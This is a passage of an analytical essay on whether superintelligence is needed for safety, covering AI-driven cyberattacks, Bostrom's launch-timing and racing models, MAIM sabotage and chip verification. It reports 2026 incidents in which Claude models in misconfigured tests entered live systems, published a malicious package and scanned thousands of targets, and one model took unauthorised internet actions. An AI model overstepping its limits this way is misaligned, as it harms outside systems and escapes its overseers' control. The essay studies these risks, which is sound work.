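None of the weaknesses was new. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice, such as prompt patching and strict access control, could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also easy to notice because the tools try so many things at once, but the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its view is therefore good evidence about the autumn's attacks, but less so about next year's.

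Good practice is also expensive, and many organisations have put it off. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Some security companies have been turning clients away because they are too busy (Kobie, 2026), though others in the industry dispute that there is a general shortage of capacity.

Attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes how David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this argument in September. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defending agent works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the same outage as an attack. It may also never be clear whether the agent's actions prevented anything. Someone therefore has to approve each step and answer for it. In November,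 American policymakers were already dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

### Models that left their tests

Defenders' own security evaluations went wrong several times in 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real outside systems, in most cases using basic methods.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In four incidents, testers told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model reached a company's live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

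Finding the incidents was hard too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of connected runs containing the fourth, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. It found no other case as serious.

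Besides the configuration mistake, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. In all these cases, people had set the task and would read the results, but this form of human direction did not keep the models within bounds while they worked. It also falls well short of the guarantee that Aguirre wants for autonomous systems.

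### Defence against a danger that AI increased

General-purpose models clearly help defenders, but they have also made attacks easier. A model that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal, unlike a better telescope, which helps detect asteroids without making them more dangerous. So part of the models' benefit is undoing harm that the same technology made possible.

Attackers' use of AI explains only part of defenders' need for general models, since serious attacks are older than language models. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Fuzzing alone missed nearly half the flaws in DARPA's contest, and a human attacker might have found some of those. If attackers had no AI, defenders would still gain from general models, but they would be under much less pressure to use them quickly.

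Now that capable open models exist, defenders have a strong reason to use general models themselves. If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker's model can find 10 of them, a defender who fixes 90 at random will still leave the attacker at least one usable flaw about two times in three. A defender who runs the attacker's model first and fixes the 10 flaws it finds will leave none. The advantage is smaller in practice because real attackers use different models and search in different ways, but whoever searches first still benefits.

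This reasoning supports giving defenders early access to a model that somebody will release anyway. It is a poor reason to build the next model, which would add new attacks along with new defences. Whether the new defences are worth the new attacks depends on how long the defenders' head start lasts and how quickly people install the fixes. For rival governments, the same reasoning becomes an argument for racing to build the next model.

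The long-term outlook may be better for defenders. Each fix removes a flaw for good, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears away dry brush. Programmers can eliminate some kinds of flaw by writing in languages that prevent memory errors. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of serious flaws in major products to such errors. General models could help translate old code into these languages, whose fixed rules would then protect the software without any AI running.

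None of this work has needed a superintelligence. A superintelligence might find every flaw in a program and write perfect patches that experts would not need to check. Hospitals and power companies would still have to install the patches on equipment they cannot easily switch off. The superintelligence would also have to stay inside computer systems that people had secured before it existed, and much weaker models escaped from their test environments in 2026.

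## Whether only general intelligence can meet unforeseen hazards

The defences described so far protect against dangers that already have a name. Ord also puts the existential risk from unforeseen man-made hazards at 1 in 30. Developers cannot collect training data on a hazard that nobody has thought of, and this is the starting point of a general argument for superintelligence:

1. People cannot foresee every existential hazard.
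2. A specialised system covers only the hazards that its developers built it for.
3. Lasting safety therefore requires something that can solve new problems quickly.
4. Only a general superintelligence could solve them quickly enough.

The first three steps establish only the need for a good problem-solver. The fourth step, which people who use the argument often leave unstated, introduces superintelligence.

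### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Deutsch on lasting safety

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He imagines a person who never ages but would still die in an accident long before the age of a million, unless they somehow cut the yearly risk almost to zero. He thinks humanity is in a similar position now that it has hydrogen bombs and may learn to make new viruses. In his view, institutions that are fairly good at avoiding disaster might keep humanity alive for another century, but not for another million years.

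He adds that natural challenges are not matched to anyone's ability to meet them. A tenth-century peasant with tuberculosis, for example, had no hope of inventing a cure. He suspects that humanity's real alternatives are "becoming smarter or becoming extinct", though he admits that the argument has logical holes. He wants researchers to work out how to make AI safe rather than simply hurry, because he thinks smarter-than-human intelligence is probably the most dangerous risk of all.

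Bostrom's 2014 book approaches this partly through the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. He argues that if people have to face several, it is better to face superintelligence first, because a safe one would help with the others, while advanced nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. This alone is no reason to rush, since he ranked the danger from AI above the risk of waiting. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people who care only about those now alive should still favour speed, and Bostrom's 2026 paper takes up their point of view.

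A looser version of the argument is common in public debate. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that holding back AI might deprive people of the tools they need against pandemics, asteroids, climate change and supply chain collapse. But he doubts that runaway superintelligence is possible and says that present systems are already transforming research at Stanford, so his argument supports more AI but not the fourth step.

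The physicist David Deutsch accepts something close to the first and third steps but rejects the fourth. According to Gervet, in *David Deutsch's worldview*, he thinks that the greatest dangers are always unforeseen, as global warming largely was in the 1970s, and that only the continual creation of knowledge can protect humanity. In his view, anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with the right knowledge. As he told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, "All evils are due to lack of knowledge." But he thinks human minds can already understand anything that has an explanation, so they don't need a higher kind of intelligence.

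Deutsch does not promise that people will find the knowledge they need in time. In a conversation with Harris in *Finding Our Way*, he said that people know in principle how civilisation and the species can survive, but that nothing guarantees either will. Yudkowsky's peasant had a brain much like those of the scientists who discovered streptomycin, the first effective drug for tuberculosis, in 1943. As Deutsch would predict, the peasant lacked only a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, but the disease was still fatal. The two men therefore disagree less about what human minds can eventually understand than about whether they will understand it soon enough.

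### Bostrom's timing models

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when launching superintelligence would give people now alive the longest or best lives. In the simplest model, people can launch it now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

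(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

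delay = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of failure today, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress, k, is about 0.051 if research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its value each year. Under the formula, the optimal delay is nearly nine years, by which time the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the figure Ord used for losing control to a superintelligence, the optimal delay is zero.

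The model favours so little delay because of deaths from ageing and ordinary disease. With an average of 40 years of life left, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting. Ord's estimates for all existential hazards other than AI add up to only about 0.1 percent a year, so protection against pandemics or unforeseen technologies has almost no effect on the recommended date.

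Bostrom also finds that valuing distant years less than near ones usually favours a later launch, as does an aversion to gambling with one's life. Better living conditions after success favour an earlier launch, and so does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully.

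Another version of the model includes safety tests, so a system that keeps passing can launch early and one that keeps failing has to wait. The tests he models can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but they are too crude to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

Medical progress without superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry its launch. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would do less harm than waiting 10 years does at present death rates. He mentions specialised AI as one possible source of such progress.

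### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out future generations, to whom Bostrom's earlier work gave enormous weight. The paper also measures how long and how well people live and largely ignores what else they want. Many people want their descendants to exist, or want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000.

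His third objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent. In 2025 Häggström argued that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weak on this point because a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement to operate, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would affect eight billion people without having asked most of them.

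Bostrom does not seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he has replied to similar criticism from readers online. He says the simplest model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He does not regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks they may be one part of a more complicated view. He finds it useful to work out each part separately, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

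That last reply is true but does not go far enough. Someone can care much less about distant generations than about living people and still think it matters a great deal whether there are any. In one footnote, Bostrom lets the risk of failure stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97 percent of people for certain. In the second case the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should therefore prefer the second case, yet hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match.

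The paper also warns that it does not support any particular policy, a warning worth taking seriously. Its calculations fairly describe what would serve a certain kind of self-interest. They are of little use for judging protection from existential hazards, because in the model human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

### A model of survival

A different model leaves out life extension and considers only whether humanity survives. Let s be the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe without superintelligence, r the yearly risk with it, and p the risk that launching it causes a catastrophe straight away. The chance of surviving for T years is:

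never launching: (1 − s)^T

launching now: (1 − p)(1 − r)^T

Setting the two equal gives the highest launch risk worth taking:

break-even p = 1 − [(1 − s) / (1 − r)]^T

| Yearly risk without superintelligence (s) | Yearly risk with it (r) | Period | Break-even launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 100 years | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 0 | 100 years | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 100 years | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Any | 0 |
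| 1% | 0 | 100 years | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 years | 63% |

The first row is close to Ord's total for hazards other than AI. In the second row, specialised defences have halved the risk, which also halves the launch risk worth taking. If they removed every hazard except the unforeseen ones, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, the break-even launch risk would fall to about 3.3 percent. Launching now would then be justified only if people were about 97 percent sure it would go well.

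Yudkowsky's argument is strongest over a thousand years, when the cumulative background risk reaches 63 percent and even a dangerous launch of superintelligence could be better than never launching. But people can also launch later. If superintelligence removes all other risk, the chance of surviving the century is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. The table below assumes that the launch risk starts at 20 percent and that research removes 5 percent of the remaining launch risk each year.

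| Launch date | Launch risk by then | Chance of surviving the century, s = 0.1% | Chance of surviving the century, s = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| In 10 years | 12.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| In 20 years | 7.2% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| In 50 years | 1.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Not this century | None | 90.5% | 95.1% |

The best time to launch superintelligence is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of survival by no more than another year of background risk would lower it. This comes after about 46 years if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, and after about 59 years if it is half that. Specialised defences that reduce background risk therefore improve the chance of survival and give people more time to make superintelligence safe.

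With the same 20 percent risk and the same rate of progress, the best choice under Bostrom's formula was to launch immediately. The results differ by 46 years because the two models measure the harm of waiting differently. Bostrom's includes the deaths of individuals, at 2.5 percent a year, while the other includes only existential catastrophes, at 0.1 percent a year.

The survival model is also sensitive to its assumptions. If research removed only 1 percent of the launch risk each year, even launching on the best date would leave an 84 percent chance of surviving the century, so it would be better not to launch during that time. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the best delay would be only about four years. Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as other dangerous technologies appear, and nobody has good evidence on how fast.

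The model also assumes that people can wait without making matters worse. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Developers might move to less careful countries or continue in secret, or governments might build a system of control that they never dismantle. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These possibilities can make a badly managed delay less useful than the table suggests, though they do not make an early launch safe.

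### How people have handled surprises

The first premise is true, but people can learn to foresee more hazards. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. Warnings like this turn an unforeseen hazard into a known one while there is still time to avoid it.

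Sometimes people discover a hazard only after the technology is in use. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out only in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling far more than anyone had predicted. NASA's satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software had flagged the extremely low readings as possible errors.

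That software illustrates the second premise well, as do the weather models that failed on storms stronger than those in their training data. But people noticed the ozone loss with an older instrument on the ground, worked out the chemistry and negotiated a treaty in 1987. Humans with tools are already general problem-solvers. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, which was soon enough because the damage built up slowly.

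Specialised systems can also help against hazards their developers never considered. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins in general, and in early 2020 published its predicted shapes for several little-studied proteins of the new Covid virus. Metagenomic sequencing can detect a virus nobody was looking for. A general-purpose model can help people choose among such tools and write software to connect them. The second premise is therefore true of many individual systems but not of people equipped with a large collection of them.

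The fourth step depends on speed. A superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if a hazard spread fast and the slow part of the response was working out what to do. Covid did not meet the second condition, because designing the vaccine took only two days. Mirror bacteria might be a better example. If they escaped into soil and water, scientists could need many years to find a way to control them, and a much faster problem-solver might limit the losses to some crops instead of most.

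People using general-purpose models would also shorten those years, so the superintelligence's advantage is only the further time it would save. The superintelligence would also have to exist before the emergency, because people who tried to build one after the bacteria escaped would have less time to make it safe and would accept a higher launch risk. The stronger version of the argument therefore supports having a safe superintelligence ready in advance, as does the survival model once the launch risk is low enough.

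### Clean air, refuges and food

Some hazard-agnostic defences do not need a fast solution either, because they block one of the few ways very different hazards could kill people.

Clean indoor air is one example, since filters and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne germs, including new ones, without having to recognise them. If ventilation replaces the air in a classroom once an hour and a filter cleans the equivalent of five more roomfuls each hour, the amount of virus in the air settles at about a sixth of what it would be without the filter. For a disease that each patient passes to three others, cutting transmission by more than two-thirds would make an outbreak shrink.

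Clean air protects people less in real buildings than this calculation suggests, because people also infect one another at close range and in other places. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, roughly one in seven susceptible children caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with more than half in classrooms without them. Later trials were less successful, probably because the children also met outside those rooms. Buses, shops and homes would therefore need clean air too, and it would do nothing against a disease that spreads through water or insects.

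Refuges protect fewer people more thoroughly. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships' passengers from landing freely, and the territory had no deaths from the influenza pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. The quarantine worked even though nobody had yet identified the human influenza virus, which scientists first isolated in 1933.

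An existential hazard has to kill everyone or prevent recovery, so a refuge could protect against some of these hazards by saving a few thousand people with the skills and supplies to start again. Remote islands, Antarctic stations and submarines already provide some isolation, though most depend on regular deliveries. A refuge that people entered only after an alarm could fail against a virus that had spread undetected for months. A better design would keep the refuge occupied at all times and quarantine new arrivals for a long period before they entered.

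Building several refuges helps if they fail for different reasons. If each independently has a 50 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe, five of them give a 97 percent chance that at least one survives. If all five rely on the same faulty air filter design, having five is little better than having one.

Food is the main problem in a nuclear winter, a volcanic winter or the aftermath of an asteroid impact that fills the air with dust. All three would ruin harvests, so the same preparations work for each. The world usually has about 30 percent of a year's grain use in storage, which would last nearly four months at normal rates, or perhaps eight or nine if people stopped feeding grain to animals and turning it into fuel.

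Another year's supply of grain for people to eat would be about 1.2 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, it would cost about $300 billion, plus storage. Governments would have to buy it gradually, because a sudden purchase would raise prices and leave poor people hungry. Even this reserve would not last through a nuclear winter of several years.

For a longer disaster, people would need food that grows with little or no sunlight. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce examined options such as growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning plant fibre into sugar and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. Other researchers have suggested seaweed, which grows quickly and tolerates dim light. Stored food would have to cover the first months while factories and farms expanded. Specialised models could help plan which crops to move where, but people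 can test the production methods now without any advance in AI.

These measures reduce part of the unforeseen risk without adding much danger of their own. None of them would stop a hostile superintelligence from finding the refuges, and food stores would not prevent a permanent tyranny. In the survival model, the measures lower s and therefore the launch risk worth taking.

### Hazards that general intelligence creates

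*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) reviews research on mass extinctions and finds no sign that intelligence helped species survive them. When an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and sheltered in burrows or water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they moved into places the dinosaurs had left empty.

Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years without inventing anything that could destroy them, while humans have built nuclear weapons after only about 300,000 years. He concludes that even a well-aligned general AI could create existential hazards, because its power to change the world could exceed its ability to predict the results.

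The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, most of which have died out, while humans are one. Organisms can also endanger themselves without intelligence. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria released oxygen into the atmosphere, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time and may have set off an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria too. Klotz also considers it speculative that a more intelligent species could survive an asteroid, but humans have since found most of the largest near-Earth objects and changed the orbit of a small one.

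His warning about new hazards is more convincing than the evolutionary evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that rapid progress in AI will bring destructive technologies, including some that nobody has anticipated. If AI compressed a century of research into a decade, people might face a century's worth of unforeseen hazards in that decade. The same progress would speed up the search for defences, but some defences, such as new buildings and food supplies, would take years to put in place.

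The calculations above mostly set r to zero, which assumes that superintelligence would end all other existential risk. An aligned superintelligence might achieve this by refusing to develop the most dangerous technologies and helping people detect anyone else developing them. But a superintelligence that followed its owners' wishes would refuse only if they wanted it to, and a government that expected a rival to build a new weapon might order its superintelligence to build the weapon first.

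## National defence as a reason to race toward general AI

Fear of a rival's next weapon also gives governments a reason to build superintelligence in the first place. The case for doing so usually combines three claims:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will have decisive military power over every country without it.
2. Only a country with an equally capable system can defend itself.
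3. The United States and other democracies should therefore build it first.

Someone can accept that superintelligence would bring great military power and still oppose a race to build it, because the race could start a war or end with nobody in control. They can also want democracies to stay ahead in chips, drones and ordinary AI without wanting any of them to build superintelligence.

### From Aschenbrenner to the White House

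Aschenbrenner made all three claims in June 2024. He compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and wanted the United States to build a lead so it could use part of that lead to work on safety. In October, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

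The Trump administration has since made the language of racing official, calling its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

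On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

These statements rarely explain what winning would mean. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and supply lines also decide wars, and a few months' lead in AI does not replace them.

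### What armed forces use AI for

Most military uses of AI need nothing close to superintelligence.

| Use | AI that does the work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Fixed tracking software, with some specialised learning | Decoys and the number of interceptors |
| Drones | Small networks that recognise a target after jamming cuts the radio link | Range, production and new kinds of jamming |
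| Logistics | Specialised forecasts of demand for fuel and spare parts | Vehicles, ships and stocks |
| Intelligence analysis | Specialised image recognition, plus general-purpose models that search and summarise reports | The quality and age of the information |
| Targeting | Specialised and general-purpose models, with people approving strikes | Bad information and too little time to check it |
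| Finding every hidden nuclear weapon | No known system, though a superintelligence might manage it | Physics and the rival's countermeasures |

The claim of decisive power over a nuclear-armed country depends on the last of these uses or on a nearly perfect missile defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list both among possible "superweapons", along with a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide.

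An attacker would need extraordinary reliability to destroy all of a country's nuclear missiles before they could be launched. If the country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The chances might not be independent, however, since a single breakthrough might reveal all the launchers at once, or a good decoy might protect them all.

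The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to gain decisive power. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare such speculation to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can rule out decisive power, but a defender without an equal system can still make it much harder to achieve. For decades China deterred nuclear attack with a few hundred warheads while the United States had thousands.

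Nuclear weapons are less useful against smaller threats. A country could hardly threaten nuclear war over every drone attack or power cut, so falling far behind in conventional weapons and hacking would be dangerous. This is a good reason for armed forces to adopt specialised systems and general-purpose models, but a much weaker reason to build an autonomous superintelligence.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

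One documented use of present AI systems is that of Maven, Palantir's targeting system, in the 2026 war on Iran. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, which would mean it used a general-purpose model under human direction.

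One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

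If a careful check took an hour, reviewing a thousand targets a day would require about 42 people working at any given moment, which a large military could arrange. As with facial recognition, though, reviewers would need evidence from outside the file. Whatever caused the Minab strike, a more intelligent model would help only if it had newer information or persuaded someone to look for it.

### A model of a careless race

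Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained mathematically why a race makes developers careless in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

score = capability − safety

The winning team's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

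Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by an amount Δ. The team behind can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing if:

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader therefore keeps its safety level at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 percent.

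Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer in capability. The table shows the average chance of disaster under this formula when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. With a wider range, skill matters more relative to skipping precautions.

| Range of capability | Enmity (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
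|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 23% | 45% |
| 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% |

In the model, if the two teams in the first row knew nothing about either team's capability, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 67 to 50 percent. Inspections that only reveal how close a race is could therefore make it more dangerous, so they would need to come with limits on what each side may build.

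This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a larger lead leaves more room for safety. If the United States increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 50 percent. But if China sped up in response, the lead would shrink again. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.6 would lower the risk by the same amount without changing the lead.

These percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks good safety practices can also help a company compete, because they attract staff and customers and pressure other companies to copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

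### Why winning could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake given the main assumptions behind the race. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

If China believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, it would have a strong reason to attack American data centres first. It could also keep up by stealing the technology if American security were weak, but perfect security would leave an attack as its only way to avoid defeat. The United States could avoid this problem if China failed to notice the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win the race, but the race would then be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

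A decisive advantage would also require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual progress. Such a jump would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have decisive power over other Americans as well as China, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, with these illustrative payoffs:

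| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Each country does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be the better choice either way. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States should do the same when:

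10p > 2p + 1(1 − p), or p > 1/9

Even 12 percent confidence that China would keep an agreement would be enough for the United States to keep it too, so checks on compliance could be far from perfect. But this depends on the low value given to racing while the other country holds back. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need more than 50 percent confidence. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement therefore requires both countries' leaders to believe that superintelligence is dangerous even for the winner, and Trump's statements suggest that he does not.

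Another of their examples shows why a government worried about superintelligence might still build it. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it. They also see a 20 percent chance that, if they hold back, China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. Officials who consider domination as bad as extinction will choose the 10 percent risk. An agreement that cut the risk from China below 10 percent would reverse their choice.

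By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues write that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Aguirre questions whether the winner of the race would hold any power. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it to its builders, partly because of its speed. An AI working at 100 times human speed would do more than a month of round-the-clock work while its overseers slept for eight hours. Developers reply that other AI systems could watch it for them, but those systems would have to be trustworthy and capable enough to do so.

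If Aguirre is right, a Chinese superintelligence would threaten Americans but would not give China control over them. The United States would still have a reason to stop China from building one, but no reason to build its own first.

It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could change that. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government would probably keep such a project quiet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

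### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond. They expect countries to sabotage any project that threatens them, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

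A country could respond to a rival's project in stages:

1. Spy on the developers' messages and devices.
2. Secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centre or its power supply with computer code.
4. Destroy the data centre with missiles.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that this situation already exists, because no data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and could push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to explain these stages to one another, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

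Under MAIM, a country would not need an equal system to defend itself, because it can cut a power line or bribe an engineer without superintelligence. If MAIM worked, the second claim in the argument for racing would be false.

But it may not work, because an AI project can approach a dangerous level without any event as obvious as a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, but by then sabotage might be too late. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, so a country could attack a harmless project and start a war by mistake.

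Another problem is that destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model that its developers have stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues present the standoff as a way to gain time for better arrangements, and do not expect it to last for decades.

### Checking limits on AI

Those better arrangements would depend on verification, as limits on nuclear weapons do. Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a register of every advanced chip, inspections, and cameras that show if someone has tried to tamper with the cameras themselves.

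Chips could also help prove where they are. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer at a known location sends a chip a message and gets a reply made with the chip's secret key within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Other features could require a chip to get regular permission to keep working, or limit how many other chips it can connect to.

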